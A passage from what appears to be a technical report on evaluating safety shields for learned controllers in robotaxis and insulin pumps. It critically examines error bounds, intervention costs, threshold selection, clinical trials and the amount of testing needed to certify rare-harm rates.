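The paper doesn't report how often the actual glucose fell within the margins, so it provides little evidence about the gate itself. The controller also bypasses the gate when glucose is high and rising, which is when a patient is likely to receive large doses. Another weakness is that the forecast covers only 30 minutes, while insulin acts for hours.

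The 95% figure depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates the margin on adults and a child then wears the pump. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and are twice as large for the child, the 22 mg/dL margin covers only 79% of cases. Exercise, illness or a new type of insulin could have a similar effect. The shield could too, because it changes the doses and so produces situations that were rare in the calibration data.

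The figure is also an average. If exercise accounts for a tenth of the cases, a margin that holds in 70% of those cases and 98% of the others still holds in about 95% overall. A patient who runs every evening gets much less protection than that figure suggests.

Liu and colleagues tested their controller on one virtual patient left out of training, who spent 88.9% of the time in range. They compare this with 75.1% for the conventional controller, but their table gives that result for a different patient. The conventional controller kept the left-out patient in range 89.25% of the time, so the new controller's advantage was less time below 70 mg/dL (3.8% instead of about 10%). A diabetes benchmark covered in the next section tests unseen patients more thoroughly.

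### Shields for a range of models

A developer can also put margins around the model's probabilities. Probabilistic shields usually need an exact probability for each response of the environment, which the developer has to estimate from limited observations. Suppose 100 pedestrians wait at a kerb while a car passes, and none steps out. The simplest estimate of the probability of stepping out is zero, and a shield that uses it will not guard against that danger. But the observations only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 3.6%.

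*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a shield from such ranges. The shield evaluates each action using the worst probabilities within the ranges and keeps the total risk below a set limit. If all the true probabilities are within their ranges, the guarantee also holds for the real system.

The ranges have to be wider when there are many of them, because a single wrong range can break the guarantee. If the model has 1,000 probabilities and the developer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, the upper limit for the pedestrians rises from 3.6% to about 10%. A shield that assumes a 10% risk at every kerb will make the robotaxi extremely slow. With 10,000 observations, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

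Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their method with shields that used simple estimates in three small simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. With small and moderate amounts of data, the simple shields often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it, but they were overcautious until more data were available, and in some cases the data were too sparse to construct one.

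The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. That many samples are easy to collect in a game but impossible to collect from patients, so a pump developer would need a simulator and separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. Ranges estimated from patients unlike the pump's users are no better than a wrong single estimate.

### Testing the error bounds

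For each proof, the developer should first write down how large an error it can tolerate, in units that a test engineer can measure. The next step is to measure how often the real system exceeds that bound in each condition separately. Finally, the vehicle or pump needs a way to notice in service that a bound may no longer hold:

| Bound the argument needs | Conditions to test separately | Warning sign in service |
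|---|---|---|
| The software reports a visible pedestrian while the car can still stop | Light, rain, fog, clothing | A pedestrian first appears inside the stopping distance |
| Position error is at most 1 metre | Distance, speed, location | Camera and lidar positions differ by more than expected |
| The sensor reads at most 20 mg/dL too high | Rate of change, sensor age, patient group | A finger-stick test gives a much lower value |
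| The sensor reads at most 30 mg/dL too low | The same | The reading stays low after a long suspension |
| One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 to 60 mg/dL | Exercise, illness, time of day | Glucose falls further after a dose than the model allows |

The measured rates are later used to estimate overall risk, but an average across conditions is not good enough for this. Herd and colleagues keep a separate count of hits and misses for each combination of conditions and update it during operation. If the vehicle assigns an 80% probability to fog, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in the alternative condition. They also tested the effect of misclassified weather by recording easy clear-day results as foggy ones. This raised the estimated detection rate in fog, and even a few such errors had a visible effect because there was so little real data from fog. The weather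 classifier therefore needs its own error bound.

When the car is in service, no one records which pedestrians its software misses, but the developer can find some of them using later frames. A pedestrian first detected at 10 metres was probably in view at 25, so the developer can search the earlier frames for her and count those where she is visible as misses. This doesn't find people the software never detects, so staff should also check a random sample of recordings by eye.

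A monitor that measures driving conditions directly can warn of trouble before an object detector misses something. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use light, rain and fog measurements to calculate how much confidence to place in the object detector of a self-parking car. They also learn the limits of safe operation from simulations, but some of the results look odd. For example, when the sun is low, one learned rule treats the car as within its limits if its headlights are dim and outside them if they are bright. An engineer should review such rules before a shield depends on them.

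When a bound no longer holds, the shield must use a larger margin or the car must slow down. If fog limits the detector's reliable range to 12 metres, for example, the robotaxi should travel at no more than 31 km/h. It also has to slow down before it reaches the fog, because at 50 km/h it needs 26 metres to stop.

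## Measuring what interventions cost

A developer who widens the safety margin to allow for fog or a poor glucose forecast gets a shield that intervenes more often. The proof doesn't cover the downsides of those interventions for passengers, other drivers and patients, so the developer has to measure them and show that the benefits outweigh them.

### What to count

The intervention rate depends on how the developer counts. If a pump suspends insulin for an hour, the patient experiences one intervention, but software that makes a decision every five minutes records twelve. A safety case should therefore give both the number of episodes per day and the share of time the shield overrides the controller.

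Unnecessary interventions are hard to count because nobody observes what would have happened without them. Suppose a shield blocks only manoeuvres with a 2% chance of a collision. Judged by outcome alone, about 98 of every 100 interventions would be unnecessary, even though a 2% risk is high enough to justify all of them. It is more useful to call an intervention unnecessary if it creates more risk than it removes. The developer can estimate both risks by simulating the situation many times, with and without the shield.

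| Measure | Robotaxi | Insulin pump | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Episodes per hour; share of plans changed | Episodes per day; share of time suspended | A low rate may mean that the shield misses dangers |
| Unnecessary interventions | Braking for someone who would have stayed on the kerb | Suspending insulin after a false low reading | The estimate is only as good as the simulator |
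| Lost performance | Longer journeys | Less time in range; higher average glucose | An average can hide a loss in one group |
| New hazards | Rear-end collisions; stops in junctions | Ketones; high glucose after a suspension | Short trials miss rare events |
| Computing time | Slowest check | Slowest check; battery use | The slowest test may not be the worst case |

### A small change in a threshold

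REDriver, which changes a car's plan when the predicted margin for keeping a traffic rule is below a threshold, shows how sharply these measures can change. Sun and colleagues tested it with Baidu's Apollo software in simulation at three junctions, in situations they had selected because Apollo reliably broke the traffic-light law there. They ran Apollo 7.0 100 times without enforcement and 100 times at each of 13 thresholds. This table gives the number of legal runs for some of those settings, with the share of plans that REDriver changed in brackets:

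| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.0 | 73 (5.1%) | 26 (2.5%) | 41 (9.0%) |
| 0.3 | 93 (3.6%) | 89 (2.9%) | 50 (9.0%) |
| 0.6 | 98 (6.1%) | 91 (3.0%) | 55 (8.1%) |
| 0.9 | 99 (7.5%) | 96 (3.6%) | 42 (7.8%) |
| 1.0 | 80 (17.3%) | 35 (42.6%) | 43 (52.1%) |
| 1.2 | 81 (16.8%) | 24 (41.2%) | 39 (52.0%) |

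At the double-lined junction, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the number of legal runs by six and doubled the share of changed plans. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 reduced the number of legal runs by 19 and more than doubled the share of changed plans. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid paths have a margin of exactly 1, so at that threshold REDriver starts to change ordinary driving. A developer who tested only up to 0.9 might have concluded that more caution always helps.

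The results at the T-junction are much weaker. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command that took priority over the repaired plan. Five of the 13 thresholds produced fewer legal runs than no enforcement. These drops could be chance, but so could the best improvement, from 45 to 55 legal runs out of 100. If REDriver had no effect, two sets of 100 runs would still differ by at least that much about one time in six, and the best of 13 thresholds would do so more often.

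Sun and colleagues count a law as "enforced" if the car obeys it in more than half of the runs, so the car could break an enforced law in 49 runs out of 100. REDriver enforced 7 of the 14 provisions they list. The other seven failed because the simulator didn't support them. For example, its car had no working fog lights. The paper's improvement figures also use whichever threshold worked best for each law or group of laws. A product needs one threshold, or a rule for switching between thresholds, set before the car drives.

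At the first two junctions, REDriver's interventions often made the car go, which is unusual for a safety system. Apollo tended to stop at a green light when it had room to pass, which broke the formal rule, and REDriver made it proceed. At a threshold of 0.9, the average journey through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. This is a gain in performance, but driving into a junction is only safe if the junction is clear, and Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. Their results cover legal runs, journey times and changes of plan. A safety case would also need the closest distance to other road users in every run.

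It would need measurements of acceleration too. REDriver moved planned positions by less than a metre on average, but even a simple repair can produce an awkward plan. In the paper's worked example, a car is due to be 24.8 metres along the road after 4 seconds, 35.9 metres after 6 and 44.8 metres after 8. The repair moves only the middle point, back to 28.2 metres. A car that followed the new plan exactly would average 1.7 m/s for two seconds and 8.3 m/s for the next two, instead of 5.5 and 4.5 m/s. Apollo's real plans have hundreds of points and it replaces them continually, so the car would not do quite this, but passengers and the driver behind would still notice a milder version.

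REDriver's check added little computing time. On a desktop computer, it took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which would fit within the 30 milliseconds that the robotaxi's timing budget allows for the shield. The developer would still have to prove a maximum running time on the vehicle's own processor.

### Braking for nothing

Unnecessary braking is hard to avoid on a city street because most pedestrians near the road never step into it. Suppose a robotaxi passes 20,000 people on the kerb for each one who walks out in front of it, and its shield brakes for 99% of those who walk out and 0.5% of the others. The robotaxi would make about 100 unnecessary stops for every necessary one.

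Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each unnecessary stop causes. If one unnecessary hard stop in 2,000 causes a rear-end collision, the robotaxi causes about one such collision for every 20 pedestrians it brakes for. Most people would accept that, since low-speed rear-end collisions are usually much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 10%, there would be 2,000 unnecessary stops and one rear-end collision for every pedestrian. The number of vehicles close behind matters just as much, so the developer should report the two risks separately for empty streets and dense traffic.

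Delaying braking for a moment while the software confirms the danger removes many false alarms, but it leaves less distance for braking. If the robotaxi is doing 40 km/h and its shield waits one second before braking for a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, the car reaches her at about 38 km/h, barely slower than if it had not braked. To make the delay safe, the shield would have to act 29 metres away instead of 18. It is harder to predict who will step out from that distance, so many of the false alarms could return.

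Gentle braking during the confirmation period is usually a better compromise. If the car slows at 2 m/s² for that second and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop instead of 29. If the alarm proves false, the car has lost only about 7 km/h, and the driver behind has had to brake less sharply than for a full emergency stop. In either case, the proof must include the confirmation period, because adding the delay afterwards to make the ride smoother invalidates the stopping distance on which the proof depends.

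The developer can test for false alarms by checking that the car doesn't brake hard when it drives over a metal plate, passes between two parked cars, or goes by a pedestrian walking parallel to the kerb. These tests need a numerical limit on deceleration, because a brief touch of the brakes affects the driver behind much less than an emergency stop. A few track tests won't find every cause of unnecessary braking, so the developer should also record every hard stop in road trials and have reviewers look for the object that triggered it.

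### Insulin controllers and unfamiliar patients

Insulin shields are easier to study in simulation, because a researcher can run the same virtual patient through the same week with different shields. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. They studied nine groups of virtual patients, made up of children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 without a pump. In each group, they trained each algorithm on one patient over simulated days, then tested the resulting controller on nine other patients for a simulated week.

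Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients in range 83% to 89% of the time, but kept unfamiliar patients in range only 74% to 78% of the time. CPO, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm performed badly even on its training patients. A controller that stayed within its limits throughout training may therefore exceed them with a new patient, which is the main reason to add a shield.

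Kwon and colleagues compared two shields. The rule-based shield reacts to the current state. It requires the patient to eat when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks extra insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin from earlier doses is still active. The predictive shield forecasts glucose over the next two hours for the controller's most likely doses, each combined with every possible meal size, and penalises combinations that would take glucose too low or too high.

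These are the results for CPO and another algorithm, PPO-Lag. All of them are for unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes, averaged over the three age groups:

| Controller | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
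| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The paper illustrates the rule-based shield's benefit with CPO, whose low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 1.8%, and its drawback with PPO-Lag, whose high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%. Comparing each controller with and without the shield gives a fairer picture. The shield slightly increased CPO's time in range but worsened its risk index, which penalises both low and high glucose, and it worsened both measures for PPO-Lag.

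The predictive shield has the better overall results, but the rule-based shield left fewer low-glucose events with both controllers. If the specification contained only the rule against low glucose, the rule-based shield would get the better safety score despite being the worse treatment. Kwon and colleagues' tables show high-glucose events rising slightly with the predictive shield for four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag, although the researchers write that it reduced both low- and high-glucose events for every algorithm.

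An assessor should ask what the event percentages measure. They cannot be the rest of the patient's time, because the three percentages in each row of the table add up to less than 100.

The gains also vary by cohort. The abstract reports gains of 13 to 14 points in time in range for CPO and PPO-Lag, but these apply to type 2 diabetes with a pump. In the same set of results, the gains were 4.7 and 8.1 points for type 1, and 5.2 and 4.5 for type 2 without a pump. In that last group, glucose under PPO-Lag also became more variable with the shield. Kwon and colleagues think this is probably because the shield triggers rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly.

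The averages may hide even larger differences between training runs, which matter because a manufacturer would ship only one trained controller. With the predictive shield, CPO's rate of low-glucose events averaged 9.7% in patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, with a standard deviation of 16.6. If that is the spread across the three training runs, one run must have had a rate of about 29% and the other two close to zero.

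The intervention rates were surprisingly similar. For the seven competent algorithms, the predictive shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions and the rule-based shield in 19% to 26%. With CPO, the predictive shield intervened about 83 times a day. Patients received much better treatment under one shield than the other, but the intervention rates alone would not have shown this.

The predictive shield needed far more computing. An evaluation of CPO took 11 seconds without a shield, 34 with the rule-based shield and 346 with the predictive one. The predictive shield is probably still fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, but the measurements come from servers, and a pump has a small processor and a battery.

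### Does the theorem cover the shield?

Kwon and colleagues also prove a theorem about low glucose. They assume that, for any action, the probability is at least 1 − α that the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε mg/dL, the patient's glucose stays at or above 70 with at least that probability. With an ε of 10, the threshold is 80. The proof is correct for an action chosen in advance, but the shield they tested differs in several ways from the one in the theorem.

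The shield makes an unsafe action less likely but does not rule it out, because it applies a finite penalty of −5, −10 or −15 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the controller gives an unsafe dose a 99% probability and a safe one 1%. A penalty of −5 divides the odds of the unsafe dose, initially 99 to 1, by about 148, so the controller would still choose that dose about 40% of the time. A penalty of −15 would make it very unlikely. If the shield penalises every dose it checked, the doses it never checked become more likely.

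The shield also switches off its forecast when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because Kwon and colleagues found that small errors in this range made it over-react, for instance by repeatedly recommending rescue food. This is a sensible way to reduce unnecessary interventions, but it removes the predictive check where the patient is closest to danger. Fixed rules still discourage larger doses when glucose is above 70 mg/dL, and the simulator rejects any dose when it is below 70, but the theorem covers neither safeguard. A patient at 75 mg/dL and falling could therefore receive a small dose that no forecast has checked.

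A subtler problem is that the controller chooses among actions that have passed the forecast. Suppose ten combinations of dose and meal would each lower a patient's glucose to 65 mg/dL, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being at least 15 mg/dL too high, which is enough to pass the threshold of 80. If the errors are independent, there is a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance that at least one dangerous combination passes and the shield steers the controller towards it.

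Limiting each action's error bound to a 5% chance of failure does not guarantee the same limit for the action selected. Errors for the same patient usually occur together, so the true chance would be between 5% and 40%. The developer can restore the guarantee by requiring the error bound to hold for all ten candidates at once, for example by allowing each only a 0.5% chance of failure. Measuring errors separately for the actions the controller took is also worthwhile.

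The margin of 10 mg/dL looks too small. Kwon and colleagues justify it as roughly twice the typical forecast error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main test. But in a test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. If those errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27% of the time for adults and 40% for children.

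A 95% bound at a single moment would need a margin of about 26 mg/dL for adults and 62 for children, and a bound over the whole two hours would need more. Conformal prediction could set such margins without assuming a bell curve. But a shield that discouraged every dose forecast to take a child below 132 mg/dL would withhold a lot of insulin. The small margin keeps the number of interventions tolerable, but it means the theorem's assumption probably fails.

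The simulated results were good for most of the controllers, and none of this contradicts them. But a safety case for this shield would have to rely on those results, because the theorem applies to a stricter shield that nobody tested.

### A trial of suspended insulin

A large clinical trial found much smaller drawbacks to a simple threshold rule. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the ASPIRE In-Home trial, which the pump maker Medtronic funded. The trial enrolled 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a preliminary period of about two weeks. For three months, 121 of them used a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a preset level, usually 70 mg/dL. The other 126 used a similar pump without this feature.

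With automatic suspension, night-time lows were 31.8% less frequent, and a combined measure of their depth and duration fell by 37.5%. The main safety measure, glycated haemoglobin, reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It barely changed in either group, and the groups differed by 0.05 percentage points.

Patients in the trial had about two suspensions a day, averaging 25.5 minutes each. These took up less than 4% of the day, while the predictive shield in the simulation intervened in nearly a third of decisions. At night, 43% of suspensions ended within five minutes, probably because an alarm woke the patient, and about 20% lasted the full two hours. When these long suspensions ended, average glucose was 93 mg/dL, and a third of readings were still below 70. Two hours later, the average had risen to 169, and 26% of readings were above 200. Some patients may have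 eaten in the meantime, but the trial did not record meals.

Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis. Patients measured their blood ketones if their glucose exceeded 300 mg/dL or they had symptoms. Of the 340 measurements in the suspension group, 8.8% (about 30) were raised, compared with 7.0% (about 17) of the 242 in the other group. A few patients who tested often could account for the difference, but a manufacturer should investigate it before claiming that suspension is harmless.

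The trial's evidence of benefit is also limited. All four severe lows occurred in the group without suspension, but this would happen about 7% of the time even if the feature had no effect. The participants were also unusually prone to lows at night, so the feature would probably prevent fewer lows in other patients.

### Why the trial and the simulation disagree

Both studies tested shields that react to a glucose threshold, and Kwon and colleagues describe their simulated shield as mimicking low-glucose suspension. But the trial's pump stopped background insulin, while the simulated shield left it running and blocked only extra doses. The simulated shield also forced meals and, at high readings, insulin doses. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced dose brings glucose too low, the shield then forces a meal, and glucose swings back up. The trial's pump could not start this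 cycle because it could neither feed the patient nor give extra insulin.

The controllers also differed. The trial added the shield to ordinary pump therapy, adjusted by patients who had lived with diabetes for an average of 27 years, whereas the simulation used a learned controller that had not been trained on that patient's data. Kwon and colleagues also made their simulated type 1 patients harder to control, for example by doubling the speed at which they absorbed carbohydrates.

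The trial and the simulation disagree partly because they used different outcome measures. Glycated haemoglobin reflects average glucose over three months, so fewer lows and more highs can each raise it slightly, and a high reading after one bad night barely changes it. The simulation counted high-glucose events directly. If the trial had used that count as its main safety measure, the downside of intervening might have looked somewhat larger.

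The trial is therefore good evidence for suspending background insulin in people who manage their own pumps. The simulation gives reason for caution about shields that also issue commands. Neither study tested a shielded learned controller in people, so a manufacturer of such a device cannot rely on the trial as clinical evidence.

Automated insulin delivery can reduce both high and low glucose. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, pooled trials of systems that adjust insulin automatically. Compared with control treatments, they reduced the time above 180 mg/dL by about two hours a day and the time below 70 mg/dL by about 20 minutes, although results varied considerably between trials. These systems can give more insulin as well as less. A shield that only withholds insulin can't lower a high reading, so any reduction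 in high glucose has to come from the base controller.

### Setting the threshold in advance

Bergenstal and colleagues set their limit on harm before the trial. Suspension would pass the safety test only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise in glycated haemoglobin, relative to the other group, was below 0.4 percentage points. It was 0.15. The 0.4 limit was arguably too lenient, since it corresponds to about 11 mg/dL in average glucose, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the results.

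The developer of a shield can use the same approach to set its threshold:

1. Before testing, write down the smallest acceptable benefit and the largest acceptable value of each cost. Have a clinician or traffic-safety expert approve these limits.
2. Try a wide range of thresholds on one set of simulated patients or traffic scenes, including some that are clearly too cautious.
3. Keep only the thresholds that meet every limit in every group. Discard any whose neighbours fail, because a small error in the model could have the same effect as a small change in the threshold.
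4. Of those that remain, choose the one with the fewest interventions.
5. Test that threshold once on new patients or scenes, and compare the unfavourable end of each confidence interval with its limit.

The last step guards against choosing a setting that did well by luck. Kwon and colleagues, for example, tested their predictive shield when patients ignored some of its recommendations. With CPO, the shield still added 3.6 points to time in range when patients followed only half of the recommendations. But for each case, the researchers tried four penalty strengths and reported the one with the best average time in range, so a shield with one fixed penalty might do worse.

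To apply the rule to REDriver's results, suppose the developer had required at least 90 legal runs in 100 and changes to no more than 8% of plans. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 would have met both limits at the double-lined junction, but only those from 0.6 to 0.9 would have met them at the single-direction junction. The rule would discard 0.6 because the neighbouring threshold of 0.5 fails, and 0.9 because 1.0 fails badly. It would then choose 0.7 over 0.8 because 0.7 changes fewer plans. The developer would need more than 100 new runs to confirm that choice, because even 95 legal runs in 100 would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 90%.

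At the T-junction, no threshold produces close to 90 legal runs. A developer under pressure might lower the requirement to 50, which is roughly how REDriver defines success. It would be safer to improve the shield or keep the vehicle away from busy T-junctions until it can meet the original requirement.

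## How much testing is needed, and how approval is kept after release

Limits set before a test are useful only if the test is large enough to tell a good product from a bad one. Making a test large enough is hardest for deaths and other serious harm, which are so rare that most tests end without any, whether or not the product is safe.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robotaxi causes serious harm at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing any is about e^(−rn). A tester wants n to be large enough that a car with this rate would have only a 5% chance of causing no serious harm. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3. A clean record over 3/r miles therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below r.

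Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet is much larger and was driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to figures from NHTSA in Government Technology. At that pace, the same formula gives these times:

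| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 6 days |

The mileages in the last two rows assume that no injuries or deaths occur during the test. A fleet only as good as human drivers would have about three injuries in 3.9 million miles, and each one would make the test longer. With one event the factor of 3 rises to 4.7, and with three events to 7.8. A single death would raise the required 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

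A developer must not keep resetting the counter after each crash until the car has a clean run. A car whose rate is exactly r passes such a test 5% of the time, so it will eventually pass if it is tested enough times. New software is a legitimate reason to start again, but if ten versions in a row are no better than the first, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of them passes by luck.

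### No severe lows in a trial, and many in use

The same arithmetic applies to patients. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested Control-IQ, the dosing software that Tandem later took to the FDA. Control-IQ has a module dedicated to preventing low glucose, so it is fairly similar to a shielded controller. For six months, 112 patients used Control-IQ and 56 used an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Control-IQ raised time in the target glucose range by 11 percentage points relative to the ordinary pump, which is strong evidence of benefit.

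The evidence about severe low glucose, meaning a low in which the patient needs someone else's help, is much weaker. Nobody in either group had one, but 112 patients followed for six months give only 56 patient-years, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 5 events per 100 patient-years (3/56). Six of the 112 patients had had a severe low in the year before the trial. At that rate, three would be expected in six months, and there would be none about 5% of the time. The trial therefore only just rules out that these patients' risk was unchanged. Since the other group had no severe lows either, the trial can't show that Control-IQ made the difference.

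After release, Graham, Mueller and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, which followed 3,157 new users for a year under an FDA programme for monitoring devices on the market. They found 9.77 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years in adults and 9.31 in children, nearly twice the upper limit from the trial.

The trial's arithmetic could still be right, because a bound covers only people and conditions like those in the test. The trial's patients attended university diabetes centres and had regular visits and calls. The later study had no visits, and most of the people upgrading an older Tandem pump installed the software themselves and trained online. The two studies also collected events differently. Graham and colleagues relied on monthly surveys that they then checked, and counted a patient at most once in each 90-day period,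 which would miss repeated lows.

They report that the rates were well below historical ones of 29.49 for adults and 19.31 for children. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the study had no control group and several of its authors worked for Tandem. Follow-up checks also removed 1,194 survey reports that did not meet the definitions or lacked supporting data, but the paper describes no similar check on the patient questionnaires behind the historical rates. A developer comparing a shielded pump with past experience should apply the same definition and checks to both sets of data.

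### Testing the assumptions instead of the harm

A proof can make the burden much lighter. If the shield's theorem covers a particular harm, that harm can occur only after an assumption has failed. The developer can then test two more frequent events instead of one very rare one:

1. Drive 30,000 miles without a broken assumption. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 miles has a break.
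2. Observe 3,000 broken assumptions, none of which leads to harm. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 break in 1,000 is harmful.

If both limits hold, harm occurs less than once in 10 million miles. Each result has at most a 5% chance of being misleading, so confidence in the two together is at least 90%. Showing this harm rate directly would take 23 million miles without harm at 90% confidence, or 30 million at 95%. The divided test needs about 37,000 miles and 3,700 harmless breaks to reach 95% confidence.

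The method reduces testing only if someone causes the 3,000 breaks deliberately, for example by wetting a test track or hiding a dummy pedestrian from the sensors. If the car has fewer than one break in 10,000 miles, waiting for 3,000 of them on the road would take more than 30 million miles, and the developer would save nothing. The method also depends on the deliberate breaks being as dangerous as the real ones.

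The assumption breaks that a team tests could easily be milder than those on real roads. Suppose the team tests brakes that deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, but on real roads one break in 20 involves ice or a failed brake circuit, and a tenth of those breaks cause harm. These cases alone produce one harm per 200 breaks, five times the limit that the track tests appeared to establish. The developer should therefore record how severe real breaks are and match the tests to them, with extra tests at the severe end.

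Undetected breaks cause a similar error. A car can measure its own deceleration but can't easily detect that it has missed a pedestrian. If the monitor misses one break in five, a true rate of 1.25 breaks per 10,000 miles is recorded as 1. The undetected breaks may also be more dangerous, because they don't trigger the fallback. If one in 50 of them causes harm, they add one harm per 2 million miles, which is again five times the claimed total.

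The divided test also doesn't measure harm that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, if the shield brakes for a real pedestrian and a van hits the robotaxi from behind, every assumption may still have held. Such harm must be counted directly and separately. This is feasible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure across a fleet.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

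In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more general way to certify learned systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. Their example is the camera network of an automatic emergency brake, for which they borrow a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours from aviation.

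The paper says that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for this limit at 99% confidence, but doesn't print the answer. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over a sample is likely to be from the true average. Even if the sample contains no failures, the number of cases needed is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer testing a thousand images a second would take about 73 million years to run the tests required by Hoeffding's inequality. The zero-event bound requires ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or 4.6 billion cases, which would take the same computer 53 days. The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any kind and does not take into account that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative, but it is too conservative to be usable for this limit.

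Levy and Perl's sampling method takes an image, adds many small disturbances such as glare or noise, and records how confident the network is in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, the method uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. But a curve that fits the middle of the data well can still be badly wrong about one-in-a-billion events. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, the estimates for small networks were within 1% of the exact answer, but an error of 1% is 10 million times as large as the failure rate they want to certify.

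The method has two further problems for a driving system. It starts from images that the network has classified correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network already misses. The limit is in failures per hour, but the samples are single images. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and the paper doesn't explain how to convert failures per image into failures per hour. The braking example is a worked plan with no measured results.

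The proposal is more useful when the limit on the failure rate is less strict. To show that a detector fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million samples, while the zero-event bound requires 4,605. A shield's developer could use such a test to check one of the sensor error bounds that the proof assumes. If an authority publishes the limit in advance, the developer also doesn't get to choose it.

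### Using prior confidence cautiously

Bayesian methods let an assessor include what she knows before testing begins, which the bounds so far leave out. She starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as miles without a failure accumulate. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, and the details they invent may determine the result.

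Conservative Bayesian methods ask her for much less. She might say only that she is 70% confident that the robotaxi's rate of serious harm is at most 1 per 100 million miles. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If she wants to claim that the rate is no more than 1 per 10 million miles, the worst prior puts 70% on exactly 1 per 100 million and the other 30% just above 1 per 10 million. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of her claim are

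(0.7 / 0.3) × e^((r − g)n)

where r is the rate she wants to claim and g is the lower rate in her original statement. These are the clean miles she needs before her confidence in the claim reaches 95%:

| Confidence before testing | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 70% | 23 million |
| 74% | 21 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 95% | None |

In the earlier example of the seven claims, a flawless proof raised the assessor's confidence from about 70% to 74%. If she uses those figures as her confidence that the car meets the lower rate, the proof reduces the testing she needs by about 2 million miles. Stronger evidence for the other claims would reduce it by far more.

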